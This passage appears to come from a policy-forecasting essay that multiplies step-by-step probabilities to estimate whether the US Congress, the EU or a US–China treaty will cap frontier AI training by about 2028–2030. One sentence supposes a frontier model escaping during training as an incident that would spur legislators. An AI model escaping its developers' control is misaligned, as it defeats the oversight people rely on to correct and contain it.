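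- On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.
- In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
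- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. If every Democrat voted to override, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Presidents have vetoed about 2,600 bills since 1789, and Congress has overridden just over 110 of those vetoes. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode one of the vetoes, on a defence bill. He leaves office on 20 January 2029, 17 days after the new Congress ends, so he can veto any bill it passes.

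### A worked example

The chance of a cap is the product of the chances at each step, given that the bill has cleared the earlier ones. The figures below are illustrative guesses for the Congress of 2027–28. A "cap" is a law, passed through any bill, that forbids training above a numerical limit. A serious incident is one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, the definition the Forecasting Research Institute uses. The last column is for a milder law that requires developers to test models above a trigger threshold.

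| Step | Cap, no serious incident | Cap, after a serious incident | Testing law, no serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee approves it with the main provision intact | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| The House passes it | 60% | 85% | 75% |
| The Senate finds 60 votes | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Trump signs, or Congress overrides him | 15% | 45% | 35% |
| All four | 0.4% | 12% | 7% |

For the first column, the product is

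$$0.30 \times 0.60 \times 0.15 \times 0.15 \approx 0.004.$$

The 15% for Trump assumes that a cap has reached him. Such a cap would have the votes of at least four Republican senators and probably the support of some AI companies, which had enough influence in May to make him call off a signing ceremony. The estimate is therefore higher than a remark like "we oppose any form of robust regulation" might suggest. Multiplying instead by the chance that he would sign Sanders's bill as it stands would make the overall odds too low.

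For the same reason, ending the filibuster would help less than it seems. If needing only 50 votes raised the Senate's odds of passing the bill from 15% to 35%, the bill could reach Trump with no Republican votes. His odds of signing it might then fall to 5%, which would put the overall odds of enactment at about 0.3%, slightly lower than before.

An incident raises the odds of a cap about thirtyfold, since it improves all four steps at once. The experts in the institute's survey gave a 62% chance of an incident this bad by 2050, and a quarter of that chance fell before 2031, which makes about 16%. Taking 10% for the life of the new Congress, the overall odds of a cap are

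$$0.9 \times 0.4\% + 0.1 \times 12\% \approx 1.6\%.$$

About three-quarters of that total comes from the branch with an incident, even though that branch is only one-ninth as likely as the branch without one. The total therefore depends heavily on the odds after a disaster, which are the weakest inputs because nobody has good data on them. A disaster in late 2028 would also leave Congress too little time to act.

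Whether an incident leads to a cap also depends on the kind of incident. The institute's panel most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. If an old, small model caused a blackout, legislators would have little reason to cap large ones. An escape by a frontier model during training would give them a much more direct reason. Trump could also respond to an incident with export controls within days, as his administration did in June, which might remove some of the urgency a bill needs.

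### The European Union

The Commission can lower the AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP by a delegated act, without a new law. If there is a 15% chance that it proposes a lower figure by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance that neither the Parliament nor the member states' governments block it, the chance of a lower threshold is 12%, far above the odds of an American cap. But a lower threshold would only subject more models to the Act's additional requirements, not cap their size.

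The pressure may well be toward looser limits. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator supervising a few hundred models has a practical reason to raise that threshold, and lowering it would add more models. EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November. Xinhua reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented plans there for seven AI "gigafactories" and at least 500 billion euros of investment in technological sovereignty.

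Turning the threshold into a prohibition would require amending the Act. The Commission would have to propose the amendment, and the Parliament and 55% of member states representing 65% of the population would have to approve it. If the probabilities of these three steps are 5%, 50% and 30%, the chance of all three happening is under 1%. An order under Article 93 against one dangerous model is much more likely, because the Commission already has that power.

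### An agreement between states

Scher and colleagues' treaty depends on a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification as a key part because the two don't trust each other. Talks between the two countries are still far from such an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written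 statement.

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would limit how capable a model may be, though independent checks could later provide the measurements that a limit would need. The G20 normally acts by consensus and cannot enforce what its members sign.

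Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, in a copy from October 2025, has two questions about a Chinese-American treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. Forecasters gave a 16% chance that both countries would be party to one by 2030 and a 26% chance that both would have signed one. Signing is easier than joining, and the United States signed the 1996 nuclear test treaty but never ratified it. The word "monitors" matters more, because an agreement that only set up an incident channel with some legal force might count.

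Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has much stricter terms. The agreement must stop training above some threshold or impose strict limits, with real enforcement such as inspections or chip controls, and the United States, China, the EU and Britain must all adopt it. A smaller coalition would also count if it committed to enforcing the ban on everyone else. In March 2026, nine traders gave this a 23% chance of happening by the end of 2033. That is almost as high as the 25% on Metaculus for a treaty by 2035 that might only monitor AI. The coalition clause explains part of this, but the only comment on the market begins "I hope so", and with so few traders the 23% probably reflects hope as well.

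If there is a 15% chance that both governments accept a binding limit in principle by 2030, a 25% chance that they then agree on a number and on inspections, and a 50% chance that both then bring the agreement into force, the chance of all three is about 2%. The 50% may be too high because a treaty that goes to the US Senate needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, though presidents can make some agreements without the Senate.

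### Which limits are nearest

A block on a single model is the most immediate prospect, because the United States has already imposed one. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that until Congress acts, the government can suspend an American developer's flagship product with little warning. Such an order requires no numerical threshold or legislative vote, but it applies only to the model that alarmed officials.

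The next step is a waiting period. Anthropic has already adopted one of 14 days for itself, and Amodei has asked for a longer one in law. A waiting period doesn't ban any model outright, so a Republican who wants to stay ahead of China could accept it more easily than a ban. Congress could attach it to a testing bill, which would put its odds somewhat below the 7% for such a bill. Companies could also agree on one without Congress if antitrust officials allowed it. Amodei's proposal for an agency that blocks models without adequate safeguards is further off because it would require a new regulator and some agreement on which safeguards are adequate.

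A compute pause needs a statute that Trump would have to accept, and the Sanders–Casar bill is the only current bill that would impose a pause. The odds of enactment are near the 0.4% in the example until something goes badly wrong or a president who wants a pause takes office. If the odds of a signature rose from 15% to 70%, the same calculation would give about 2%, and the Senate would be the main obstacle.

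A maximum number of parameters, the limit named in Kalshi's and Polymarket's terms, is the furthest from being enacted. Kalshi's document links to the bills of the 2023–2024 Congress, when people still commonly described models by their size. No bill or treaty draft described here would cap parameters, and engineers would soon point out to a legislator who proposed it that mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters at a time. If Congress did pass a cap, it would almost certainly be based on FLOP or test results, and Kalshi's contract would still pay out.
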